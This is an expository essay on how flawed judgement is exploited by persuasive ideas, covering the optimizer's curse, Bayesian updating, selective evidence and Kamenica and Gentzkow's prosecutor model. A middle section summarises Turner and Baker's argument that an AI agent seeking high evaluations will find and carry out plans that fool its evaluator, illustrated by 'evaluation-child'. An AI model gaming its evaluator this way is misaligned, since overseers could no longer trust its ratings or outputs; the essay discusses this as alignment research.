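# How agents are persuaded by bad ideas, and how they can correct their own judgement

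## What it means for an idea to exploit one's judgement

People often believe false things because their evidence is missing or misleading, but sometimes the fault is in how they judge. A salesman's warm manner can raise a customer's opinion of a car without making the car any better, and people can accept a theory because it is tidy. Propaganda exploits weaknesses like these, and so do rumours and superstitions that nobody designed. People can also fall for their own ideas.

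An *evaluation process* is whatever an agent uses to judge how true, good or promising an idea, argument or plan is. In a person, it is usually a mix of gut feeling, explicit reasoning and old conclusions that the person has never re-examined. An *adversarial input* is an idea that the evaluation process rates highly because of a flaw in the process, whether or not anyone designed the idea to exploit that flaw.

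### A term borrowed from machine learning

The term "adversarial" comes from research on image classifiers, programs trained on labelled pictures to name what a new picture shows. Such a program can match human accuracy on ordinary photographs and still badly misjudge an image designed to mislead it. Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, describe two kinds of misleading image: nonsense patterns that the program classifies as familiar objects, and ordinary pictures with slight, seemingly irrelevant changes that shift its answer. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) notes that testing a program on ordinary pictures may not reveal this weakness. The same paper extends the phenomenon well beyond machine learning, to the camouflage and disguises that deceive human eyes. It places both under Goodhart's Law, the observation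 that a measure stops being useful once someone makes it a target.

In 2018 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, proposed that many AI safety problems probably have counterparts in humans. Dai saw no reason to expect human values and reasoning to lack adversarial inputs. For values, these might be options that part of a person's motivation cannot resist, such as a more powerful version of today's addictive video games. Adversarial inputs to reasoning would be arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong.

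The proposal rested on Dai's argument that people's instincts formed on a narrow range of situations and shouldn't be relied on outside it. Suppose a computer game accidentally evolves creatures that seem sentient. May the player switch it off? Does it help to save the game first, if the player never means to resume it? Does it matter if identical creatures are living in other copies of the game? Nothing in people's past has tested their reactions to such questions. On this view, people may judge sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define region of possible inputs. Outside it, they would often judge badly, and would sometimes rate terrible ideas highly.

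### What the analogy adds

Paul Christiano, who works on aligning AI systems with human intentions, accepted that people behave badly on some inputs. He asked what else the analogy contained, since the details of the problem and the available remedies looked quite different to him from those for security holes in machine learning. Dai answered that the analogy affects how much we should distrust human judgement. If people just have the equivalent of software bugs, which show up in rare and peculiar cases, we can still trust them nearly everywhere else, but much more distrust is warranted if they judge well only in a small range of cases.

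That is a real difference, but it is an empirical one that an analogy cannot settle. Dai has since asked for research on how much of a problem this is.

The nearest thing to direct evidence concerns eyesight. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) altered pictures to mislead neural networks, then gave people very little time to classify them. The paper had some subjects choose between two wrong labels, to rule out the possibility that the alterations merely made the pictures harder to see. Subjects picked the label the alterations targeted more often than the half expected by chance. In a further test, the alterations also raised people's error rate.

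Zhou and Firestone tested whether people can predict how machines misread images. In eight experiments, people looked at misleading images and guessed which label a machine would prefer. They guessed well, even for images thought to be unrecognisable to humans. But people can predict a machine's mistake without making it themselves. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes people as invulnerable to the altered images under normal viewing conditions, so looking for longer evidently helps a lot. It is unknown how far this applies to arguments and values, and a person weighing an argument has no unaltered original to compare it with.

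Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, saw plenty of reasons to doubt the parallel when the two discussed it later. People are much smarter than the systems in which researchers had found adversarial examples, and they keep one another in check. Both points have some force, but persuaders are also people, as clever as their audience, and mutual checking works only to the extent that people's weaknesses differ. Images that mislead one classifier often mislead others with different designs and training data, a puzzle that *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) takes up. People who share a weakness can likewise all be misled by the same idea. Dai had already suggested Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as possible cases of people exploiting other people's judgement, and all of these spread among people who talked to one another constantly.

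Rohin Shah, also an AI researcher, raised a disanalogy in 2018 that is harder to answer. Explicit human reasoning has worked well in environments very unlike those in which humans evolved, whereas classifiers fail on images very close to the ones they learned from. Shah agreed, on balance, that persuasive wrong arguments are a plausible counterpart to adversarial images, and he and Dai discussed how far intuition and explicit reasoning can check each other. The small-island picture makes a strong claim and is still a conjecture. The weaker claim, that some ideas succeed because of flaws in human judgement, does not depend on it, and Christiano saw little disagreement about this weaker claim.

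### Wrong by what standard?

Another commenter on Dai's proposal asked how a person's values can have a "flaw" if those values are themselves the standard. When a classifier mislabels a picture, anyone can compare the label with the thing in the picture, but there is nothing similar to compare values with.

Dai admitted to having no formal account, but offered the intuition that a value system behaves more or less at random outside its small region, and that it does not seem right to treat random output as what the person really values. The commenter still disagreed, arguing that a person faced with two utterly alien situations would surely be indifferent between them. If someone then talked that person into a preference, the change would have more to do with beliefs about the situations than with values.

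Dai suggested that many ineffective charities might be adversarial inputs to the part of the mind that estimates how much one's actions help others. There is nothing wrong with a donor's wish to help, but the donor's estimate is wrong, and facts about the charity can show it. Truth is the standard for judging such an estimate, as it is for factual claims generally, although the person making the judgement often has no way to check.

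Plans should instead be judged by their later results. An investment adviser can compare how safe a strategy looked beforehand with what happened to the client's money. Someone who orders coffee on a friend's advice finds out within a minute whether the friend was right. Results are a noisy guide because luck can make a sensible bet lose or a reckless one win. A worse problem is that a plan can change the person who judges its results, so a recruit may look back on joining a cult with delight.

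For values themselves, the best candidate for a standard is what the agent would endorse on reflection, with more information and enough time to sort out conflicting intuitions. But nobody has a description of what their fully reflective self would endorse, and reflection is itself an evaluation process with its own flaws. In a later discussion, Dai conceded this and made the more modest claim that people do things they later regret, having rated them highly in ways they no longer endorse. Such cases are enough to show that adversarial inputs exist, but they don't provide a complete list of them.

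A person can miss an adversarial input at first and identify it later, or someone else can identify it. A buyer can fall for a sales pitch on Monday and see through it on Friday, and the buyer's sister may see through it at once. One participant overlooked this when posing a dilemma in which either people can never identify their adversarial inputs and the problem is hopeless, or they can and are immune.

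Even with the standard fixed, a flaw may not be worth removing. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* describes an experiment in which researchers trained classifiers only on adversarial images. The classifiers then did well on new natural images, so the misleading patterns must have carried real information. When the researchers removed such patterns from the training images, the classifiers became harder to mislead but less accurate on natural images. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* observes that human illusions often have a similar origin, exploiting mechanisms that usually improve perception but fail on unusual inputs.

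Everyday judgement relies on many cues that are useful only some of the time. A fluent, confident speaker may well know more than a hesitant one, on average, until speakers learn that fluency persuades people. So a flaw, under this definition, is any feature of the process that makes it rate an idea higher than the standard warrants, even if the same feature is useful elsewhere.

### Sources and lookalikes

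A persuader may build an adversarial input on purpose, as when an advertiser tries twenty slogans and keeps the one that sells, whatever the merits of the product. The spread of ideas can also produce an adversarial input without an author, since a rumour that people enjoy repeating will last longer than a duller, more accurate one. People can also find adversarial inputs through their own search. Someone who badly wants to open a restaurant goes through business plans until one looks unbeatable, and it may look unbeatable because its costs are the hardest to estimate. In each case, the process selects ideas for their appeal, and an appealing idea can still be bad.

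Plenty of mistakes have nothing to do with any of this. A doctor who prescribes a drug before anyone has discovered its side effect is ignorant, and has judged correctly on the evidence that existed. A tired examiner who gives an essay too high a mark has made a random error. The same examiner would probably mark it lower the next day, and averaging the marks of several examiners would remove most of the mistake. Now take an essay that gets high marks from every examiner because it is long, and all of them confuse length with quality. Averaging does nothing about that. (Random errors cause trouble of their own when a person picks the best of many options, because the option that comes top has often had a lucky error.)

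A justified change of mind is hard to tell apart from an exploited one because the two feel the same from the inside. They differ in whether the argument would have seemed as convincing if its conclusion had been false. For example, a juror might switch to "not guilty" after watching footage of the defendant in another city at the time of the crime, which a guilty defendant could seldom produce. But a juror who switches because defence counsel was charming could have been won over just as easily if the defendant were guilty.

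The definition must also cover bad arguments for true conclusions. Suppose a man decides that smoking causes lung cancer because his horoscope warned him off cigarettes. His conclusion is true, but the horoscope argument is still an adversarial input, because it seems like a strong reason to him only through a flaw in his judgement, and it would have persuaded him of a falsehood just as easily. One therefore has to specify what is being evaluated and for what quality. The man rates the horoscope far too highly as a reason, while his belief about smoking deserves a high rating as a claim about the world, though he isn't yet justified in being sure of it.

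A sound argument, meaning a valid one with true premises, can also lead to a conclusion that its hearer finds repellent. An eighteenth-century planter hears that the people he has enslaved suffer as his own family would, that nobody may inflict such suffering for profit, and that he must therefore free them and lose his fortune. He is outraged. The argument is not an adversarial input, and the flaw in his judgement is more likely to be the outrage. Yet revulsion is sometimes the better guide. One commenter on Dai's ideas imagined a grand theory of society that calls for killing a whole class of people, and preferred to trust the gut feeling against it. For someone who cannot tell whether an argument is sound, disgust at the conclusion may be evidence that a premise is false. Under the definition, what matters is whether an argument's appeal rests on a flaw in the listener's judgement. Listeners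 often cannot see this in the middle of an argument, but they can ask how reliable their feeling of being convinced is.

### What acceptance is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, answers that question. In its simplest form it reads:

odds afterwards = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability that an idea is good divided by the probability that it is bad, before anyone has examined it. The evidence here is that the idea has passed one's own evaluation, so the likelihood ratio is the probability of passing if the idea is good divided by the probability of passing if it is bad. A ratio of 8 means that a good idea is eight times as likely to pass as a bad one. If the ratio is 1, passing gives no information about whether the idea is good.

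Suppose a lenient judge reviews 100 ideas, of which 10 are good. The prior odds that an idea is good are 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. The judge accepts 8 of the good ideas and 9 of the bad ones. Good ideas pass 80% of the time and bad ones 10%, so the likelihood ratio is 8 and acceptance raises the odds to 8 to 9. Of the 17 accepted ideas, 47% are good. The judge is quite perceptive but still accepts more bad ideas than good ones, because there were so many bad ones to begin with.

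Suppose a judge becomes stricter and now accepts only 5 good ideas and 2 bad ones. The share of good ideas among those accepted rises to 71%, but the judge also rejects half of all the good ideas.

The strict judge has a higher *threshold* than the lenient one, meaning that an idea must seem more convincing before the judge accepts it. Their *discrimination*, or how well they tell good ideas from bad ones, is almost the same. In the simplest model from signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling signals from noise, the scores of good ideas and the scores of bad ideas form two bell curves of equal width. Discrimination is the distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, and the threshold is the score an idea needs to be accepted. The distance calculated from the judges' figures is about 2.1 for the lenient judge and 2.0 for the strict one. Raising the threshold makes a judge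 accept fewer bad ideas but reject more good ones, and lowering it does the opposite.

Now suppose that someone tunes the bad ideas to the lenient judge's tastes, so that 81 of the 90 pass.

| Judge and supply of ideas | Good ideas accepted (of 10) | Bad ideas accepted (of 90) | Good share of what is accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge, ordinary ideas | 8 | 9 | 47% |
| Strict judge, ordinary ideas | 5 | 2 | 71% |
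| Lenient judge, tuned bad ideas | 8 | 81 | 9% |

The likelihood ratio has dropped from 8 to about 0.9, so acceptance now counts slightly against an idea. Picking ideas at random would do better, since 10% of them are good, and so would picking from the ideas the judge rejected, where 2 of the 11 are good. The judge has not changed, but its ability to tell good ideas from bad also depends on which ideas it is given. Testing it on ordinary ideas would not have revealed the problem, just as testing a classifier on ordinary pictures can fail to reveal its weaknesses.

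Raising the threshold doesn't help here, because in the bell-curve model the tuned bad ideas score higher, on average, than the good ones. If the judge becomes strict enough to accept only 5 good ideas, about 60 bad ones still get in, and the share of accepted ideas that are good falls to just under 8%. The greater danger is that a judge who never learns of the tuning will keep applying the ratio of 8, which was correct for ordinary ideas, and so give each accepted idea a 47% chance of being good when the true figure is 9%.

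## How searching for the best idea selects for error

A judge who compares many ideas and keeps the one that looks best can end up with a bad one, even if nobody has tuned it. A couple who view ten houses will overrate some and underrate others, perhaps because it was sunny on one visit and rainy on the next. They buy the house they rate highest, which they have probably overrated, because overrating a house makes it more likely to come top.

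In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) gave the name *optimizer's curse* to this tendency to overestimate whichever option has the highest estimate. The couple will tend to overestimate the house they rank highest even if they are not optimists and their errors average out to zero across all ten houses.

### How large the overestimate is

Suppose that all the options have a true value of 0, and that the errors in their estimates follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The winning option's estimate is then entirely error.

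With two options, the winner's error is the larger of two random draws. Two such draws lie 2/√π, or about 1.13, apart on average, and their midpoint averages zero. The larger draw is therefore half of 1.13 above zero, which is 0.56. For any number of options n, the formula is:

average error of the winner = ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the share of the curve below x. Any of the n options can win with an error of x if the other n−1 errors are all smaller. The winner's average error is 0.85 for 3 options, 1.54 for 10, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. As long as the errors follow a bell curve, each tenfold increase in the number of options adds less to this average than the one before.

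Real options usually differ in value, and larger differences weaken the curse because an option can then rank first by being better, not just by being overestimated. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with equally spaced true values. After correcting an error in the simulation, Smith and Winkler (2007) raised the average overestimate from 0.22 to 0.54 when neighbouring options are one standard deviation apart. At that spacing, the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations, the overestimate falls to 0.07 and the decision-maker picks the best option 98% of the time.

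### Discounting the winner

Smith and Winkler also proposed a remedy, which they called "disciplined skepticism". The agent pulls each estimate back towards what options of that kind are usually worth, and pulls harder when the estimates are noisier. If true values and errors both follow bell curves, Bayes' rule gives:

adjusted estimate = A + V / (V + E) × (estimate − A)

A is the average true value of such options, V is the variance of the true values, and E is the variance of the errors. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation.)

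Suppose A is 0, and true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1. The fraction in the formula is then one half. Estimates now vary with both the true values and the errors, so their standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41, and the highest of 100 estimates averages 1.41 × 2.51, or about 3.55. The true value of that option averages only 1.77. An agent who halves the estimate will be right on average, and doesn't need to know how many options were compared, because an option with an estimate of 3.55 is worth 1.77 on average whether it was the best of 100 or the only one considered.

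Discounting can also change which option looks best. Suppose one job looks worth 3, based on careful research with an error of 0.5, and another looks worth 4, based on a hunch with an error of 2. Someone who takes these estimates at face value will choose the second job. After discounting, though, the first is worth 2.4 and the second 0.8.

To use the formula, the agent has to know how large its errors are. If it believes they are half their real size, it will multiply by 0.8 instead of 0.5 and expect 2.84 from the best of 100.

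| Options compared | Estimate of the best one | What it is worth on average | What an agent who thinks its errors are half as large expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.74 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.84 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.67 |

Even the overconfident agent still benefits from searching more options here, because the winner of a larger search is worth more. But its overconfidence does more harm as the search grows. The gap between the value it expects and the value it gets rises from 0.24 with two options to 1.38 with a thousand.

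An agent can estimate some of the numbers it needs from the options themselves. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, as did the statistician's own paper a year later. This method estimates the average and spread of the true values from the data instead of assuming them. For instance, someone who has hired forty people can look at how they turned out before deciding how much to trust an impressive interview.

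### When a few errors are enormous

When an estimate is far higher than any the agent has seen before, the option might be that good, the error might be that large, or both might be fairly high. If value and error both follow bell curves, a fairly high value combined with a fairly large error is much more likely than an extraordinary value or error alone, so each accounts for part of the estimate.

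Errors are *heavy-tailed* when extreme ones are much more common than under a bell curve. The highest estimate is then most likely due to a single huge error, so it carries almost no information about the option's value. If the errors can be arbitrarily large, a search over enough options may pick one no better than a random choice.

A single blind spot can make an agent's choices much worse. Suppose the numbers are the same as before, except that one plan in a hundred, at random, hits a blind spot that adds 10 to its estimate. An agent who compares ten plans has about a 10% chance of meeting such a plan, and its choice is worth 0.99 on average instead of 1.09. With a hundred plans, the chance is 63% and the average value drops from 1.77 to 0.77, so comparing a hundred plans is now worse than comparing ten. With a thousand, about ten plans hit the blind spot and the agent picks the best-looking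 of those, which is worth about 1.06, less than half of what it would get without the blind spot. These figures assume that the plans in the blind spot are no worse than the others. If they are harmful, as frauds are, the results are even worse.

Halving the estimates doesn't help, because a plan estimated at 10 still scores 5 and beats every rival whose estimate is accurate. An agent that knew about the blind spot would reject any plan estimated near 10 as too good to be true, but the agent may not know. Turner and Baker (2022), in *Don’t design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, repeat a warning that the Bayesian remedy assumes the agent is right about how much values and errors vary. If the agent is wrong somewhere, a search over a very wide range of options is likely to find the mistake and magnify it.

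### Agents that want a high evaluation

The couple viewing houses wanted a good house, and their errors were bad luck. Alex Turner and Garrett Baker were concerned with agents that want a high evaluation for its own sake. They were writing about AI, and about designs in which one part of a system proposes plans and another part grades them. Their argument can be set out in steps:

1. The agent's main aim is to find the plan that a certain evaluator rates as highly as possible.
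2. The evaluator makes mistakes, and rates some bad plans very highly.
3. If plans can be long and varied, there are so many of them that some bad plans get higher ratings than any good one.
4. An agent that searches well enough will find such a plan.
5. The agent will prefer that plan, because a high rating is what it wants.

A capable enough agent will therefore carry out a plan that fools its evaluator. Making the agent more capable makes this more likely.

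The third step is the most open to doubt. One commenter pointed out that an evaluator could give full marks to a single plan, such as sitting in a chair and chewing gum in a particular way, and zero to everything else. Such an evaluator would have no errors for a search to exploit. Turner accepted this and limited the claim to cases where the agent is meant to find a good plan that its designers couldn't have specified themselves. Those are the cases where a search is useful and where the evaluator has to judge unfamiliar plans.

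Turner and Baker illustrate the argument with a mother whose son has been getting into trouble at school. In their example, she can choose what he will care about. She could turn him into what they call evaluation-child, who wants to do whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, or value-child, who wants to work hard and behave well.

At first the two boys behave alike. But as evaluation-child gets cleverer, he realises that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and would unconsciously rate a plan higher if it kept him near the gym. So he works a little less and spends more time near the gym. Later he works out that if he drew certain strange marks on a blackboard and tilted his head at the right angle, her rating would jump from 8 or 9 to 10,000,000, and he has no reason not to do it. Value-child might discover this too, but he would have no use for it because the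 marks wouldn't get his schoolwork done.

Value-child can still make terrible mistakes. Another commenter imagined him reading popular neuroscience, deciding that brain surgery would make him more hardworking, and dying when a friend attempts it. Turner agreed that he could be this foolish. But value-child doesn't want to be wrong about which plans lead to hard work and will try to avoid it, whereas evaluation-child is looking for plans that his mother misjudges.

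### Can one avoid the problem by searching less?

Turner argued in the discussion and in later essays that people, unlike evaluation-child, can use an evaluation without making a high evaluation their goal. For example, someone might think of five ways to spend the day with a brother and pick the one that sounds most fun. Turner also reported usually considering at most three plans. Habits and quick judgements about what is worth thinking about rule out most options before any comparison starts. With so few plans to compare, the overestimates should usually be small. A researcher in a bad mood might pass over the best of three projects, but that mistake is unlikely to do serious harm.

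Turner thinks a wise agent will also leave large parts of the search space unexamined. Before thinking about a plan, it can ask whether thinking about plans of that kind is likely to go well. In the discussion, Vivek Hebbar suggested how even a flawed evaluator might do this. Suppose an agent evaluates the policy "consider every plan I can and do whatever I rate highest". If it knows that its evaluations have flaws, it can predict that the plan it rates highest will probably exploit those flaws, so it gives the policy a low rating and does something else.

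People do this all the time. A recovering gambler doesn't go to the casino to weigh up the odds, and a shopper on a budget may decide not to look at the expensive phones. Both know roughly where their judgement fails. The defence is much weaker for someone who doesn't. One participant in a related discussion argued that the plans an agent has no time to consider won't automatically be the dangerous ones, and that an agent that could recognise the dangerous ones would already have solved half the problem.

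Without that knowledge, an agent can only search less in general. In the example with the blind spot, stopping at ten plans instead of a hundred cuts the chance of encountering a misjudged plan from 63% to 10%. If there is no blind spot, stopping early only lowers the value of the chosen plan from 1.77 to 1.09.

Where the plans come from also matters. One commenter expected that asking a language model in the normal way for an essay praising a company would give something reasonable, while searching for the text with the best score would tend to produce "good good good" for hundreds of words. On this view, human planning works because people choose among ideas that are already plausible, instead of picking the highest-scoring one from everything conceivable.

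Rohin Shah made a related point against Turner. Considering only two or three plans doesn't in itself make an agent safe, because safety also depends on how those plans were produced. A customer who hears a single sales pitch has hardly searched at all, but the salesman may have tried fifty pitches before settling on that one. The risk therefore depends on the total *selection pressure*, meaning how strongly a search, a persuader or the spread of ideas selects for the ones that score highly.

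### Shah: both children need good evaluation

Shah's main objection was about how value-child gets his values. Suppose his mother praises him whenever he seems to be working hard. If she misjudges what she sees, he may come to value doing difficult things, enrol in harder and harder courses, and get worse and worse grades. To teach the right values, she has to evaluate his behaviour accurately. But if she could do that well enough, evaluation-child couldn't fool her either. Shah concluded that both designs face the same underlying problem, that plans are hard to evaluate accurately, and that it was unclear which design was more promising.

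Another participant replied that more has to go right with evaluation-child. He must care about his mother's evaluations, and they must hold up against anything he can think of. Value-child only has to care about the right thing, and can then use his intelligence to avoid mistakes.

The disagreement is partly about how accurate the evaluation has to be. Shah conceded that fairly good evaluation might be enough to teach values, while evaluation-child might require nearly perfect evaluation. A mother who judges most of her son's afternoons correctly may well bring up a hardworking boy, because he isn't looking for her mistakes. But a single badly misrated plan is enough for evaluation-child to go wrong, if he can find it.

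But Shah's other argument applies even after value-child has learned his values. An AI that cares about making diamonds might think of a cheaper method that leaves some impurities, and would then have to decide whether the results are still diamonds. Because it makes so many, even a tiny saving on each one adds up, so it has a reason to look for changes that its concept of a diamond will permit. A student who values hard work has a similar problem in deciding whether reading with the television on counts. In both cases, the agent's search for an easier way tests the limits of its own idea of what it values.

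The participants eventually agreed that the answer wasn't obvious, though the one defending value-child still thought him the better bet. For someone judging their own ideas, Shah's objection seems right but incomplete. People who care about the truth want to correct their mistakes, but they may still not know which of their beliefs are mistaken.

### Dai: those who search less may lose

In the discussion under *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, Wei Dai raised the concern that competition would keep agents from staying cautious for long. An agent that always looks for the highest-rated plan should beat one that doesn't in a fair contest, such as an economic one in which both start with equal abilities and resources.

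Turner thought this was backwards. An agent that considers every plan has to protect its evaluations from the worst plans it might come across. That takes effort the agent could spend on something useful if it never considered those plans.

Either Dai or Turner could be right, depending on the errors. In the bell-curve example without a blind spot, the best-looking of a thousand plans is worth 2.29 and the best-looking of ten is worth 1.09, so Dai's wide searcher does much better. With the blind spot, those values fall to 1.06 and 0.99, and an agent who compares ten plans does better than one who compares a hundred. The example leaves out the time and effort of searching, which would favor Turner's side, and the possibility that the wide searcher finds and fixes the blind spot, which would favor Dai's.

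Dai also doubted that people are as safe as Turner suggested, because they already limit their search in the way Turner recommends and still get scammed and invent or join cults and crazy ideologies. Turner replied that most of these cases involve other people trying to win support for their ideas. Dai agreed that this is sometimes true, and gave Scientology as a possible example, but thought that many strange religions and philosophies come from people sincerely trying to answer hard questions for themselves.

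Turner was partly persuaded and asked where to read more. Dai suggested the historical episodes in *Extraordinary Popular Delusions and the Madness of Crowds*, a book Dai hadn't read, and the Heaven's Gate cult, whose members killed themselves together in 1997. These cases show that people act on disastrous ideas, but not how often people come up with such ideas on their own or how many sincere inquirers reach sensible conclusions.

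But Dai's argument holds even if no individual searches widely. If one plan in a hundred hits a blind spot, someone who considers three plans has about a 3% chance of coming across such a plan, and about thirty in a thousand such people will. A society can therefore steadily produce bad ideas even if each of its members is fairly safe, and Dai feared that an AI doing as much thinking as a whole society would run the same risk.

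Dai preferred making evaluation more reliable to giving up wide searches, and gave charitable funders as an example. They consider many more proposals than an ordinary donor does, and some applicants are trying to exploit them. Nobody tells the funders to give up, and they respond to the danger by trying to make their evaluations harder to fool. Turner thought it would be foolish to design a system from scratch that contained such applicants, but agreed that in a world full of people seeking status and power, funders should strengthen their evaluations.

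Dai hoped for an eventual understanding of correct reasoning that would let people and AI systems safely consider any idea, or at least know which ones were dangerous to think about. Nobody has such an understanding, so for now people have to partly limit their search and improve their judgement as best they can.

### Looking for a convincing theory

Turner describes two versions of a man called Bill. In one, Bill finds his workshop broken into and his diamonds missing, and quickly considers whether to call the police or think of other explanations first. In the other, Bill wants only to believe that he has diamonds, so he studies psychology and neuroscience to learn how to deceive himself better. This second Bill resembles evaluation-child, with his own mind in the role of the mother.

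Few people set out to deceive themselves so openly. But someone looking for a theory has to rely on a feeling of conviction to tell when they have found one, and they can easily start pursuing the feeling instead. One commenter noted that people almost by definition do what feels like a good idea to them, but this is different from working out how to get that feeling and then doing whatever produces it.

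A historian trying to explain why an empire fell might read widely and settle on a theory that seems right. So far, she could want either the truth or just the feeling that she understands. Then a colleague points out that the theory appeals to her mainly because it makes a good story. This is a reason to trust the theory less, so she will probably want to hear more if she wants the truth, but will just be annoyed if she wants to feel that she understands.

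In a thought experiment from the discussions, a genie offers someone a 30,000-word book perfectly designed to convince its reader that it contains the solution to a hard problem. A person who wants the solution has little reason to think the book contains it, and good reason not to read it. Only a person who wants to be convinced should be eager to read it. Turner likewise thought a sensible planner wouldn't much want to be given the highest-rated plan of all, except perhaps out of curiosity.

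The resemblance can be closer when the evaluator is someone else. A student who has worked out that an examiner likes long essays with plenty of quotations may stop thinking about the subject and write to please the examiner. A speechwriter who tests lines on an audience does the same thing. If they later come to believe what they wrote, they have searched for persuasive ideas and then been persuaded by them. People can also want a particular conclusion to be true, which is where motivated reasoning starts.

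Wanting the truth doesn't remove the optimizer's curse, because nothing in the calculations depended on the agent wanting to be fooled. If the historian sincerely compares a hundred theories and keeps the most convincing, she will probably overrate it, just as the couple overrated their house. But wanting the truth does make her errors more like random draws, because she isn't steering towards the kinds of theory that she overrates. It also gives her a reason to discount the winning theory and to listen when someone warns her.

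Her subject makes this harder, because she can't rerun the fall of an empire to test a theory. The couple will discover the damp in their first winter and can be more careful with the next house. But on many questions in history and philosophy, people may compare theories for a lifetime without learning how large their errors are, and therefore how much to discount the theory they like best.

### Improving the evaluation

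Dai described how considering more plans makes a person more likely to find an unusually good one, but also more likely to fall for an adversarial input. The person can respond by adjusting the search, including how many plans to consider and where to look for them, or by improving how they evaluate plans, so that a wider search becomes less risky.

Dai listed several ways of doing the latter. A person can look for patterns in their own and other people's mistakes, or think about ethical dilemmas and try to resolve conflicts between the different parts of their judgement. They can also talk to other people selectively, study more philosophy, and get better at explicit reasoning. Dai was describing a personal approach and gave no evidence that any of these methods works. Hebbar had also written about agents improving their own evaluations, and another participant asked for concrete examples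 of times Hebbar had done this, and of apparent improvements Hebbar had later regretted.

An agent can gain a lot by reducing its errors. In the bell-curve example, an agent who compares 100 options gets one worth 1.77 on average. Searching ten times as widely raises this to 2.29, while halving its errors and still comparing only 100 options raises it nearly as much, to 2.24. With half the errors, the agent's raw estimate of the winner is only 0.56 too high, compared with 2.29 too high after the wider search. But halving the ordinary errors does nothing about a blind spot, which the agent has to discover before it can correct for it.

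## How chosen evidence persuades a careful reasoner

A reasoner who goes by the evidence to guard against their own blind spots can still be misled by other people, who often decide which evidence to gather and which to pass on. They can persuade through those decisions without lying. *Propaganda* is communication chosen to move an audience to a view that serves the sender, whether or not each statement in it is true.

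### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants to convict every defendant and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt seems at least as likely as innocence, so without further evidence she acquits everyone.

The prosecutor decides how to investigate, including whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the experts. The law then makes him report the full result, whatever it is. A perfect investigation would get him 30 convictions in every 100 cases, but he can do better with a worse one:

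P(incriminating result if guilty) = 1

P(incriminating result if innocent) = 3/7

Of 100 defendants, this investigation incriminates all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An incriminated defendant is therefore 50% likely to be guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60 people, although she knows only 30 are guilty.

She also knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible, and she allows for it. Her beliefs are accurate. Half of the defendants she considers 50% likely to be guilty are guilty, and everyone she acquits is innocent. The prosecutor influences her verdicts without deceiving her or relying on a flaw in her judgement.

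Bayes' rule restricts the prosecutor, because the judge's beliefs must average out to the 30% she started with. They do, since 60% of cases end at 50% and the other 40% end at zero. But he can choose how her beliefs are spread around that average. Lowering her belief from 30% to zero doesn't hurt him, because she would have acquitted those defendants anyway, and it lets him raise her belief to exactly 50% in the other cases. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender can always gain this way if the audience wouldn't do what the sender wants by default and a slight change in its beliefs wouldn't change what it does.

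The investigation doesn't help the judge, who reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, just as she would by acquitting everyone. She would do better if she were known to convict only when she is at least 90% sure of guilt. To win convictions, the prosecutor would then have to order an investigation that incriminates only 1 innocent defendant in 21, and the judge would get about 97 verdicts in 100 right. A higher threshold didn't help against bad ideas tuned to a judge's tastes, but it helps here because the prosecutor has to report honestly and can only meet a higher standard with better evidence.

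### Showing one test out of five

Now suppose the prosecutor can run five tests and show the judge only one result. Each test incriminates 80% of guilty defendants and 20% of innocent ones, independently of the others. The judge thinks he ran a single test, so she uses a likelihood ratio of 4. An incriminating result raises the odds of guilt from 3:7 to 12:7, a probability of 63%, and she convicts.

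But an innocent defendant has a 67% chance of failing at least one test out of five. Almost every guilty defendant will fail at least one too, so the correct likelihood ratio is only about 1.5. The probability of guilt is 39%, and the judge should acquit.

| Evidence the judge sees | Guilty convicted (of 30) | Innocent convicted (of 70) | Right verdicts (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
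| A perfect investigation | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| The investigation that suits the prosecutor best | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| One test out of five, which she takes for the only one | 30 | 47 | 53 |

The judge now does worse than if she had seen no evidence, even though every result she saw was genuine. She thinks she has learned that the defendant failed the test, but she has really learned that the prosecutor could find a test the defendant failed. This time her judgement is flawed, and the incriminating result is an adversarial input.

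### When silence gives the sender away

If the judge finds out there were five tests, she can ask for the other four. If the prosecutor could show them but refuses, she should assume they all cleared the defendant, which makes the probability of guilt less than 1%.

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed this kind of reasoning in 1981. In one model in Milgrom (1981), *Good News and Bad News*, buyers expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable to the product.

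In a simple model of a used-car market, every car has an inspection score between 0 and 100, with all scores equally common. Sellers can show the score or hide it, but can't forge it. If buyers valued cars with hidden scores at the overall average of 50, every seller with a score above 50 would show it. The remaining hidden scores would then average 25, so sellers with scores above 25 would show theirs too. This continues until only the worst cars have hidden scores, and buyers can assume that any car with a hidden score is one of them. Economists call this process unravelling.

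This depends on buyers knowing that the seller has a report. Suppose that half of the sellers never had an inspection, and that buyers can't tell which ones. Sellers whose cars scored below about 41 can now withhold their reports and pass as uninspected, and buyers value every car without a report at about 41. A missing report still lowers the value buyers put on a car, but much less than before.

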